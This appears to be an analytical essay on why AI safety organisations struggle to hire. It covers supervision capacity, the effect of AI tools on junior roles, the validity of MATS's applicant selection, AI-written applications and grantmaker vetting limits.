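The review says there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. Commenters objected strongly. One pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded more than 130 years ago, with chapters in every state and about four million members. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements have also been recruiting and organising people for decades. The commenter suggested that AI safety employers who can't find such people may be looking in the wrong places or may prefer the people they already have.

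The review's writer conceded that experienced field-builders exist but said they were hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely include the term. This explains why a quick search might fail, but not why employers can't advertise through the movements the commenter named. The organiser of a career bootcamp told Linnik and Ismaili that a relatively large number of its participants were accomplished professionals who wanted to move into fields such as AI safety, and the organiser asked for introductions to employers who needed them.

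Some evidence suggests that outsiders can succeed. MATS reported in 2024 that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety. It thought that amplifiers were plentiful in the general population but that too few were moving into AI safety from other fields. One organisation told Linnik and Ismaili that a senior professional with no AI safety experience had learned enough in weeks and then greatly improved the organisation's efficiency.

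The main disagreement is about how long this learning takes. Several people told Linnik and Ismaili that a competent senior professional needs only weeks to learn the context for most such jobs, while the judgement and relationships that come with seniority take years to build. If so, employers that insist on context from the start are excluding people they could soon train.

A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that outsiders could come to understand the field's strategy in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. An accountant might never need to understand it, but an employer would then have to limit that person's chances of promotion. The case for hiring outsiders is strong for accounting and similar work, but much less certain for a chief of staff who makes decisions in a director's absence, because few successes are on record and there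 is no count of outsiders who took such jobs and failed.

Critics also argue that employers create some of the scarcity by combining too many requirements in one job. One commenter on *AI safety is maturing* said organisations could not define what they needed, so they wrote poor job descriptions and screened for the wrong things. Another proposed splitting off short projects, such as improving a recruitment process or writing a communications strategy, so an outsider could do useful work while both sides decided whether to continue.

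A small organisation with eight staff can't pay for a separate strategist, recruiter and office manager, so it looks for one person who can do all three jobs. An organisation with 80 staff can divide the work into narrower posts, where experience from other fields matters more and familiarity with AI safety matters less. 80,000 Hours knows of at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If small size is the main reason job descriptions are so demanding, that nonprofit's posts should become easier for outsiders to fill as it grows.

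## Why not hire promising juniors and train them?

The usual reason given for not hiring more of the rejected juniors and training them is that training takes up the time of senior staff, who are already scarce. An organisation's supervision capacity is the number of less experienced people its senior staff can manage well. An organisation that has reached this limit has to refuse good applicants even if it has the money to pay them.

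### What employers told MATS

The main evidence for this explanation is 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He also wrote the report on the interviews. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, had founded an organisation, or were in charge of hiring. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and foundations.

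According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore make offers mainly to people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away, and who usually have experience already. Few juniors get the supervised work that would make them senior, so the shortage of supervisors continues.

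Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision. A beginner needs five hours and someone who is nearly independent needs one, so the researcher can take on two beginners or ten nearly independent people. Once two beginners have started, the organisation has no room for a third, however talented. If it reserves the time for more independent people and none apply, it ends up with an open post and many rejected beginners.

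Fellowships only partly solve this. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some work is also hard to learn outside the organizations that do it. For example, AI companies need engineers to build safety methods into their products without making the models worse at other things. They mostly fill these jobs with their own experienced engineers, who already know their systems.

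The report summarises impressions and doesn't state how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as their main limit. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and held fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. It also trains junior researchers and asked for donations at the end of the report, so it benefits if readers decide the field should invest more in developing people. When a commenter asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

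### How many people can ten supervisors train?

Suppose ten senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, and all 30 places are full. Within a year, six of the juniors become supervisors. They open 18 new places and vacate their own six, so the organisations can hire 24 people. That is one in ten applicants if 240 people apply, and one in a hundred if 2,400 do.

The table shows how the number of hires changes if one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

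| What happens during the year | Supervisors at the end | Places for juniors | Juniors already there | New hires possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six juniors become supervisors | 16 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| The same, but each supervisor can manage only two people | 16 | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| The same, but each supervisor can manage five people | 16 | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| Only two juniors become supervisors | 12 | 36 | 28 | 8 |
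| Six juniors become supervisors, but two of the original ten leave | 14 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Six juniors become supervisors and all six leave | 10 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Six juniors become supervisors and two more arrive from another field | 18 | 54 | 24 | 30 |

If *p* juniors become supervisors and each supervisor can manage *r* people, *p*(*r* + 1) posts open up. Each supervisor who leaves closes *r* posts, and each junior who leaves opens one, so if *r* is 3, it takes three junior departures to offset the loss of one supervisor. A supervisor who moves from one AI safety organisation to another opens three posts at the new employer and closes three at the old one.

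The example also shows that a shortage of supervisors doesn't have to last. The number of supervisors grew from 10 to 16, or 60% in one year, and would keep growing at that rate if a fifth of juniors became supervisors every year. The actual field seems to be growing more slowly. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the number of AI safety researchers was rising by only about 25% a year. With three juniors per supervisor and no departures, that would mean only one junior in 12 becomes a supervisor each year. Possible reasons for the slower growth include slow promotion, departures, limited money and employers' caution about growing.

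Many people offer to supervise. Kidd wrote that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, and MATS accepted only about a quarter of them for winter 2026. It may have judged the rest unsuitable or lacked the money and staff for a larger programme. One critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on what they considered the real problems in technical alignment. If so, some capable supervisors were available and MATS did not use them. These applications don't show that employers have spare managers, though, because mentoring someone for three months is a smaller commitment than managing an employee.

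A shortage of supervisors also can't explain why some fellowships leave places empty.

### Why organisations avoid growing quickly

Besides needing a supervisor, new staff have to learn who is responsible for what, keep up with colleagues' work and agree on plans with them. The number of possible pairs of colleagues grows faster than the number of staff, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among 20. An organisation can avoid most of this coordination by dividing its staff into teams, but then it needs people to lead the teams and keep their work consistent.

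Replying in February 2026 to Nicolae's forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, wrote that a cause can need more people while its organisations lack the management capacity to take them on. Barnes added that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to integrate new staff. Barnes's other explanation for the field's apparent contradiction was that applicants often lack context or particular skills.

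This fits MATS's 2024 interviews, in which growing organisations wanted managers more than they wanted extra researchers. An organisation can make the manager's job easier to fill by separating it from research leadership, as Google DeepMind had done by 2024.

Some people in the field also worry that fast growth would lower its quality. Kidd says that an influential 2022 memo made this case against mass recruitment, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He thinks programmes can recruit widely and still select strictly at later stages, and notes that AI companies have been doubling or tripling in size each year. A critic answered that the people a programme tries to filter out will learn to imitate the qualities it selects for, which makes every later selection less reliable. Kidd replied that MATS had felt little pressure from rejected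 applicants to lower its standards.

A few of the larger, well-established organisations in the 2025 interviews clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. To applicants, they look the same as teams short of supervisors, because both say they need people and reject nearly everyone. But training more supervisors wouldn't help these organisations hire, because their executives would have to allocate more posts.

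### What AI does to the case for training juniors

Senior researchers have traditionally supervised juniors in exchange for work they have no time to do themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. AI agents can now do much of this work. The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years, demand would fall for juniors who mainly carry out technical work, while research taste would become more valuable.

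They also reported that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than beginners do. Experienced engineers notice when generated code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The tools therefore raise the standard for new staff even though they make the work easier.

Anthropic's own hiring figures fit these expectations. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that juniors made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers were also putting more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in an interview quoted in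 The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

The number of juniors can grow even as their share of staff falls. Anthropic tripled in size over the year before the study. If its technical staff tripled too, a drop in the junior share from 21% to 14% would still mean twice as many juniors.

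The study covers the whole company, so the change may be larger or smaller in its safety teams. Anthropic also sells the agents whose effects it describes. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. As of July, Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the study, had seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market overall, according to Fortune (2026). Both findings can be true, because a company that uses AI unusually heavily may change long before the national figures do.

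The agents also need supervision. Managing them took up 22% of Anthropic employees' work, up from 10%, and about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can produce. A senior researcher can spend a spare hour on a junior or on several agents, and the agents are likely to produce more that week. Only the junior can become another senior colleague, but that takes much longer.

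### Can AI also choose the experiments?

If research taste is what remains for people, juniors would have to acquire it without the routine work that taught it to earlier researchers. But AI models have become good at part of research taste too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a model on. The experts had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert or model described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the expert or model then decided what to try next. The experts and models all had the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

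Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end is above the human standard. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

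So people can't count on a division of labor in which AI runs the experiments and they decide which ones to run. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems, and each came with a score that showed whether an experiment had helped. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

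AI agents have done similarly well on some safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. Public tests already existed for all of these problems, so the agents could easily check their progress.

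Models seem weaker at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced safety researchers score research proposals, then tested whether models could pick the better one from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and stronger models have come out since. Human taste was not very consistent either, since the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another.

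For now, people seem most likely to keep an advantage over AI in choosing problems and judging results that have no clear score. Few juniors can show an employer that they are good at this. AI could still make juniors easier to train. If a model can suggest the next experiment, a senior researcher could spend less time on each junior and supervise five people instead of three, which would raise the number of hires in the example from 24 to 36. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether this is happening in AI safety.

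Anthropic has also started to look for senior people in other fields. It invited professors, company founders and very experienced engineers to apply by 22 November 2026 for a paid residency of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often already have these skills. If the residents later lead teams, the field will gain supervisors without another AI safety organisation losing any. At first, though, each resident needs a mentor at Anthropic.

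### Would an employer in a hurry train people anyway?

Nicolae was not satisfied with Barnes's explanation and compared AI safety with technology hiring during the COVID-19 pandemic. When demand rose sharply, many technology companies quickly hired people who didn't quite fit, because they needed the capacity and were willing to train them. Nicolae argued that employers with an urgent need behave this way, and that an organisation that waits for someone who can deliver at once with little supervision probably has enough good applicants to be choosy. Nicolae also asked why funders and employers don't put more money into middle managers, onboarding and training if management really is the limit.

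One answer is that a large company can absorb more hiring mistakes. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that Google had nearly 50,000 employees in 2013 and could take more risk on any one hire. In a research group with three senior staff, a junior who needs one day a week of a senior colleague's time uses a fifteenth of the group's senior time. In a company with 3,000 senior staff, the same junior uses a fifteen-thousandth, and the company probably has another team to move them to if the job doesn't work out.

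This is a good reason for small nonprofits to be careful, but not for the large AI companies, which have grown about as fast as Nicolae says an urgent employer would. Anthropic did so mainly by hiring experienced people, which suggests that an employer in a hurry trains juniors only when it can't hire enough senior people. Small nonprofits can't hire enough senior people, but they also have the least time to train anyone.

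Another commenter replied that few people in effective altruism know how to manage staff or expand an organisation, and that this expertise is developing too slowly to create many jobs. But this shortage of expertise supports Nicolae's proposal to invest in management.

Belief in short timelines can weaken the case for training. If an employer expects the most important decisions about AI to come within two years, a junior who needs two years to become independent will be ready too late. But the same belief can strengthen the case for training a junior who needs only six months. An employer who leaves a post open for eight months while looking for someone fully prepared could have trained that junior in the meantime, if somebody had the time to do it.

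Meta, Amazon and Google, which expanded during the pandemic, each cut more than 10,000 jobs in late 2022 and early 2023, after demand had grown more slowly than they expected. Their example shows that employers can expand quickly when they want to, but it is weaker evidence that all the extra staff were useful.

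## How well can employers tell who will do good work?

An employer that can train only one or two juniors has to find the right ones among hundreds of applicants. Psychologists measure how well a selection method does this by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. A method with a validity of 0 is no better than drawing lots, while one with a validity of 1 puts everyone in the right order. Squaring the validity gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores explain, so scores with a validity of 0.5 explain 25%.

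### What a validity of 0.5 means for the best applicants

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and the selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, which is high for a hiring method. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, only about 24 of the 100 people who would do the best work get in. The other 76 are rejected, and their places go to people who would do less well.

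The table repeats the calculation for other validities. Its last column uses standard deviations, a measure of spread. About one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.

| Validity | How many of the best 100 get in | Average performance of the 100 people admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | same as the average applicant |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 standard deviations above |
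| 0.3 | 14 | 0.6 above |
| 0.5 | 24 | 1.0 above |
| 0.7 | 39 | 1.4 above |
| 0.9 | 64 | 1.9 above |
| 1 | 100 | 2.1 above |

A score with a validity of 0.5 is still well worth using. About 88 of the 100 people admitted would do better than the average applicant, and 58 would come from the best fifth. The programme's staff would therefore see good work from most of their fellows and have little reason to doubt their selection process, even though it had rejected three-quarters of the best applicants.

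Using the same score as a first screen excludes fewer of the best applicants. If the programme uses it only to remove the bottom 60% of applicants, about 81 of the best 100 remain. If the programme removes the bottom 80%, 58 remain.

### How MATS scored its applicants

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is a May 2026 analysis of MATS data, which is also the source of the earlier figures on the summer 2026 round. It consists of 31 short studies covering five cohorts. It names no author or publisher, but it probably came from inside MATS, because one of the studies credits some of the work to a person who runs the MATS application process, according to MATS's staff page.

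For the summer 2026 cohort, language models gave each applicant to the experimental track a composite score. Research skills made up 50% of it, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical score came from machine-learning engineering, and the rest from software engineering and mathematics. Research experience counted in full if it was close to the mentors' work, but at only 60% if it was distant.

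*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of the 31 studies, compared these scores with mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 29% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, 8% of those in the next fifth, and 3% or fewer of those in each of the bottom three fifths.

The study also reports the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 across the whole track, but MATS had used the composite to decide which applications mentors would see, so most low scorers could not have been ranked. Among the 791 applicants whose applications reached mentors, it was 0.68.

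A few applicants reached mentors despite missing the cutoff, and their results give some idea of whom it excluded. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS advanced 14 of them for their high coding test scores, and mentors ranked five. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had met the cutoff. MATS also advanced 118 people with low composite scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all applicants in the track who reached mentors.

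So the composite mostly removed weaker candidates, but it also removed some whom mentors would have wanted. If mentors would have ranked even 5% of the 892 people in the track who never reached them, that would be about 45 more candidates, equal to over a third of the number of offers. The true percentage is unknown because the people let in as exceptions were not a random sample.

### Did the scores predict how fellows performed?

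A mentor's choice is a prediction, which can be tested by how well fellows do once they start. The summer 2026 fellows had only just started when the analysis appeared, so it relies on mentors' ratings of earlier cohorts. Mentors had rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and the four ratings were averaged into a single score out of ten.

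*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at a commercial coding test that MATS gave to applicants in three cohorts. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at all the usable data from the applications, including the coding test, education and the number of skills on the applicant's CV. For the two later cohorts, the data also included reviewers' scores for independence, publications, technical ability and motivation.

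| Cohort | AUC of the coding test for admission | Correlation of the coding test with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2025 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but they did not get better ratings as fellows. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between test scores and ratings was about −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.23 to +0.06. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. By autumn 2026 MATS was using a different test, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a successful applicant's account. Applicants had to write checks on the output of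 AI models instead of solving standard programming problems. No published evidence yet shows whether the new test predicts performance better.

The site's figures for the last column are inconsistent. According to the site's summary, application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in ratings, but the study's table has 34% and 26% for the two later cohorts. An overview page also gives the sample sizes for the first two cohorts as 37 and 58, but the study has 57 and 67.

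Even the lower figure may be too high. A statistical model with many features and few people will explain some of the variation by chance. The study seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others. If none of them had any predictive value, the model would still explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation in the three cohorts, on average. The usual correction for this, which the study doesn't apply, reduces 8%, 34% and 26% to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3.

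### Why this does not make selection a lottery

Mentors rated only the people who got in. When a programme admits only the top scorers, their scores are all similar, and the small differences between them are a poor guide to who will do better. This problem is called range restriction. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% on that score alone. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.21. With only 70 fellows, the margin of error is about ±0.24, so a useful test could easily appear to have no value.

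MATS did not admit people on the coding test alone, which also distorts the result. Applicants with poor test results got in only if they were strong in some other respect. One applicant, who described the process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, scored 435 out of 600 on the new test, apparently near the bottom of the scores that others reported online, but had also written or co-written three research papers, one of them with a well-known mathematician. If people like this do good work, the test will look useless or even harmful when judged on fellows alone, although it might help to separate good from bad in the full pool of applicants.

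MATS could measure the test's validity properly by admitting a few randomly chosen low scorers and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. But those places could otherwise have gone to applicants it thought were better.

The ratings are also a rough measure of performance. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor of overall quality explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four marks. Some fellows may be good at everything, but people who form a good general impression of someone tend to mark them highly on every scale, which psychologists call the halo effect. Most fellows are rated by their own mentor, and some mentors are probably stricter than others.

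Reviewers also scored research plans that fellows wrote during the programme, and those scores barely agreed with mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. Both measures could still be accurate, since a fellow can write a poor plan and then carry out good experiments. But no application score can predict both well when they agree so little. If half the variation in mentors' ratings were noise, a true validity of 0.5 would show up as 0.35, before any effect of range restriction.

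Some evidence suggests that applications predict publications. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow went on to publish. These are probably too high, because the study tested its models on the same fellows used to build them, and one cohort had only 21 people. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was reviewers' scores for past publications.

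MATS also compared its composite with a five-hour research-engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed for applicants to their joint group of mentors. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test. But these people had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction severely affects the result.

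Together, the studies suggest that MATS can recognise clearly weak applicants but has much more trouble ranking the good ones. According to the study of application features, precise ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Many of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list may therefore have been as good as those who got in.

Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from summer 2024 to winter 2026, even though MATS changed how it selected people. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection process does. Alternatively, mentors may judge fellows against other recent fellows, which would keep the average the same even if everyone improved.

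Some of the apparent randomness comes from mentors wanting different things. The autumn 2026 applicant applied to nine groups of mentors and was rejected by eight, as well as by two other fellowships, before joining the group run by OpenAI's safety team. If just one of the nine groups, chosen at random, had assessed this person, the chance of rejection would have been eight in nine.

### Are other employers any better at it?

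MATS's results look fairly ordinary compared with research on hiring in general. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies and found that most selection methods predict performance less well than psychologists had thought. Its 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the new estimates with the standard ones from 1998.

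| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (a task from the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimates fell largely because researchers had been overcorrecting for range restriction, which occurs when test scores vary less among the people studied than among applicants. They raised the correlations they observed by an amount taken from studies that followed applicants into the job. But about 80% of the studies had instead tested people who were already employed. Employers had usually chosen those people by some other method, so their scores on the new test varied almost as much as applicants' scores, and the correction was too large. Critics reply that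 the new estimates mostly omit the correction and may therefore be too low.

An employer that used only a structured interview to choose 5% of applicants would find about a fifth of the best 5%. Combining several methods works better. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across every combination of five common methods. Validity also varies between employers. For about one in ten, a structured interview would have a validity below 0.18.

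Job-specific methods generally predict performance best, which supports the field's heavy use of work tests. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, and Sackett and colleagues point out that these tests generally don't work for entry-level jobs where people learn after they start. Employers therefore have better tools for choosing an experienced engineer than a junior who might become one. This gives them another reason to prefer experienced people, besides the supervision that juniors need.

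Two effective altruism student groups have tested how well they select applicants, though for introductory fellowships where students read and discuss the movement's ideas, not for jobs. The Yale group interviewed applicants, scored them on several criteria and usually admitted about 15. It then ranked fellows by how involved they later became in the group. Over four rounds, the correlations between this ranking and the interview scores were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers had already noticed that some people who barely got in became extremely involved. They decided to accept everyone above a basic standard if the fellowship had room, and to guarantee a later place to those it had no room for.

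Readers objected that Yale had the same problem of range restriction, because it compared only the people it admitted. The organisers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. Even so, each round was too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship. For spring 2019, the correlation could have been anywhere from −0.75 to 0.5.

The student group at the London School of Economics had too many applicants to interview individually, so it held group interviews in which four to six applicants discussed an article and solved problems together. Interview scores predicted how well fellows later contributed to discussions, while scores for the written application, which covered qualities such as altruism and career prospects, did not. The sample was small, and the student group's facilitators judged both the interviews and the later discussions, which may have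 strengthened the correlation. The result still fits the research on hiring, because the interview closely resembled what fellows would go on to do.

### What happens when AI writes the application

A well-written application used to be evidence that the applicant was suited to the job and wanted it, because people sending out dozens of applications would not take the time to address each advertisement in detail. AI models can now write a detailed application for anyone in seconds.

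In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs such as building a web page. They studied coding jobs, for which each worker sends a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job description, and estimated effort from the time the worker spent on the proposal.

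Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Most bids were between $30 and $250, so this was a large advantage. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailored proposals, because tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. Once the tools had spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

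Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and removed written proposals from it. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because able workers tended to charge more and employers could compare little besides price. Workers' reputations on the website and other visible characteristics were little help, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

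This was a simulation that assumed applications had become completely uninformative. AI safety employers also have work tests, interviews and references, so their losses should be smaller. But they have to rely more on those later stages, and each one takes staff time.

A detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 772 of the 2,104 MATS applicants in summer 2026 (37%), according to *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. It flagged about half the answers to questions on technical governance, but 7% to 12% of writing samples. On one essay question that nearly everyone answered, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers it flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers appeared human-written.

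The study could not show whether reviewers had penalised AI text or weaker applicants were more likely to use it. The detector also makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. A rule against AI text could therefore exclude good candidates and miss applicants who use AI skilfully.

AI can also help people cheat on tests. In summer 2026, 393 applicants took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a fictional research project. MATS identified 24 of them as having misused AI. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top-graded applicants' 64.4. If MATS hadn't noticed the misuse, the 24 would have looked like some of its best candidates. Mentors ranked only three of them, compared with 26 of the 55 top-graded applicants.

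### Can AI read the applications too?

In summer 2026, the language model that produced MATS's composite score also compared each application with descriptions of the mentors' work and recommended whether each group of mentors should consider the applicant. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* checked 9,143 of these recommendations.

The model had recommended 251 of the 257 applications that mentors went on to rank, or 97.7%. That is only about 7 percentage points better than chance, because the model recommended 91% of all applications, and picking the same share at random would have included about 91% of the ones mentors ranked.

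Its recommendations did somewhat predict mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applications it strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and 0.7% of those it advised against. But mentors could see its advice, which may have influenced them. The study also covered only people who had reached the final stage, so it couldn't measure how many good applicants the earlier AI screening removed.

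Human reviewers predicted mentors' ratings better than the new AI method did in the one direct comparison. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* applied part of the AI method to CVs from two earlier cohorts. The AI's counts of applicants' skills explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. According to the study, the comparison was unfair to the AI method because it left out the more detailed scores that MATS used in 2026.

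With 2,200 applicants, the alternative to an AI screen may be a hurried human one, and the analysis doesn't compare the two. MATS could check its AI screen by mixing a random sample of the rejected applications into those it sends to mentors, without telling them which had been rejected. If mentors ranked almost none of the rejected applications, the screen would be saving time while losing few applicants the mentors wanted.

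## Who pays to find out whether an unproven candidate is good?

Employers could learn more about applicants by spending longer on each application, setting longer tests and trying more people out in the job. All of this takes time and money, and the people who provide them are often not the ones who benefit.

### What a hiring round costs

In the 2026 interviews about getting into the field, estimates of the time employers spend on each CV ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. Reading 500 CVs would therefore take between four and 42 hours. The interviewers calculated that if each of the 500 applicants spends four hours on the form, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours are spent by the person who gets the job. Even if 90% of the applications were AI text that took almost no effort, the other 50 applicants would spend 200 hours, which is more than a month of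 full-time work.

Many applications take longer than four hours. The applicant who wrote about a season of fellowship applications spent 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular groups of mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS did not offer the applicant a place, but ERA did after an application that took three and a half hours. One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

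Hiring takes more of employers' time in the later stages. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, reported spending about 400 hours on 66 applications when it was hiring an operations analyst and a research analyst. Three people did most of the work, spending about 30% of their working hours on it during the round. The application form had 13 long questions, and two people marked every answer. The foundation made two job offers, so each offer took about 200 hours. It thought the time was well spent, but it doubted that its interviews had added much and advised busier employers to hold fewer.

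The foundation's staff spent about six hours per application. At that rate, reviewing the 670 applications for the special-projects job would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's time. An employer with that many applicants has to reject most of them after a quick look, however good its later tests are.

Some employers pay applicants for their time. One person who applied for research jobs at Open Philanthropy in 2018 received $1,100 for about 20 hours of tests and interviews. Unpaid processes favour people with money. The commenter who spent at least 101 hours on applications that year had more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents. Small organisations find it harder to pay for tests, but an employer that doesn't pay has little financial reason to keep its tests short.

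### The argument that too few people can judge projects

The 2019 post about 20 unsuccessful job applications prompted another writer to ask why the movement's money was not creating jobs for people like the applicant. The writer's answer, *EA is vetting-constrained*, appeared on the same forum in March 2019. The writer, whom Agarwalla (2020) names as Toon Alfrink in *Collection of constraints in EA*, stayed anonymous at first to protect projects that might need money from the funders the post criticised.

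Alfrink argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars, many talented people looking for work, and perhaps 10 to 20 young organisations that wanted money to hire those people. Alfrink knew at least five of the founders personally. Before funding a founder, a grantmaker has to find out whether the founder can do what they propose. Alfrink thought that grantmakers had too few staff to do this, so they favoured established organisations and people with good references. Alfrink's remedy was to expand vetting and fund more organisations, which would then hire.

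Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One start-up reached the interview stage with a grantmaker, which rejected it, saying that the grantmaker lacked the expertise to judge such projects and relied on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still had not replied when Alfrink wrote. Alfrink also quoted 80,000 Hours, which had said that donors did not give more partly because too few grantmakers could assess projects. EA Funds, which makes grants from the movement's pooled donations, seemed to Alfrink to spend most of its money on safe bets that needed little vetting. Alfrink accepted that high standards probably explained some rejections too.

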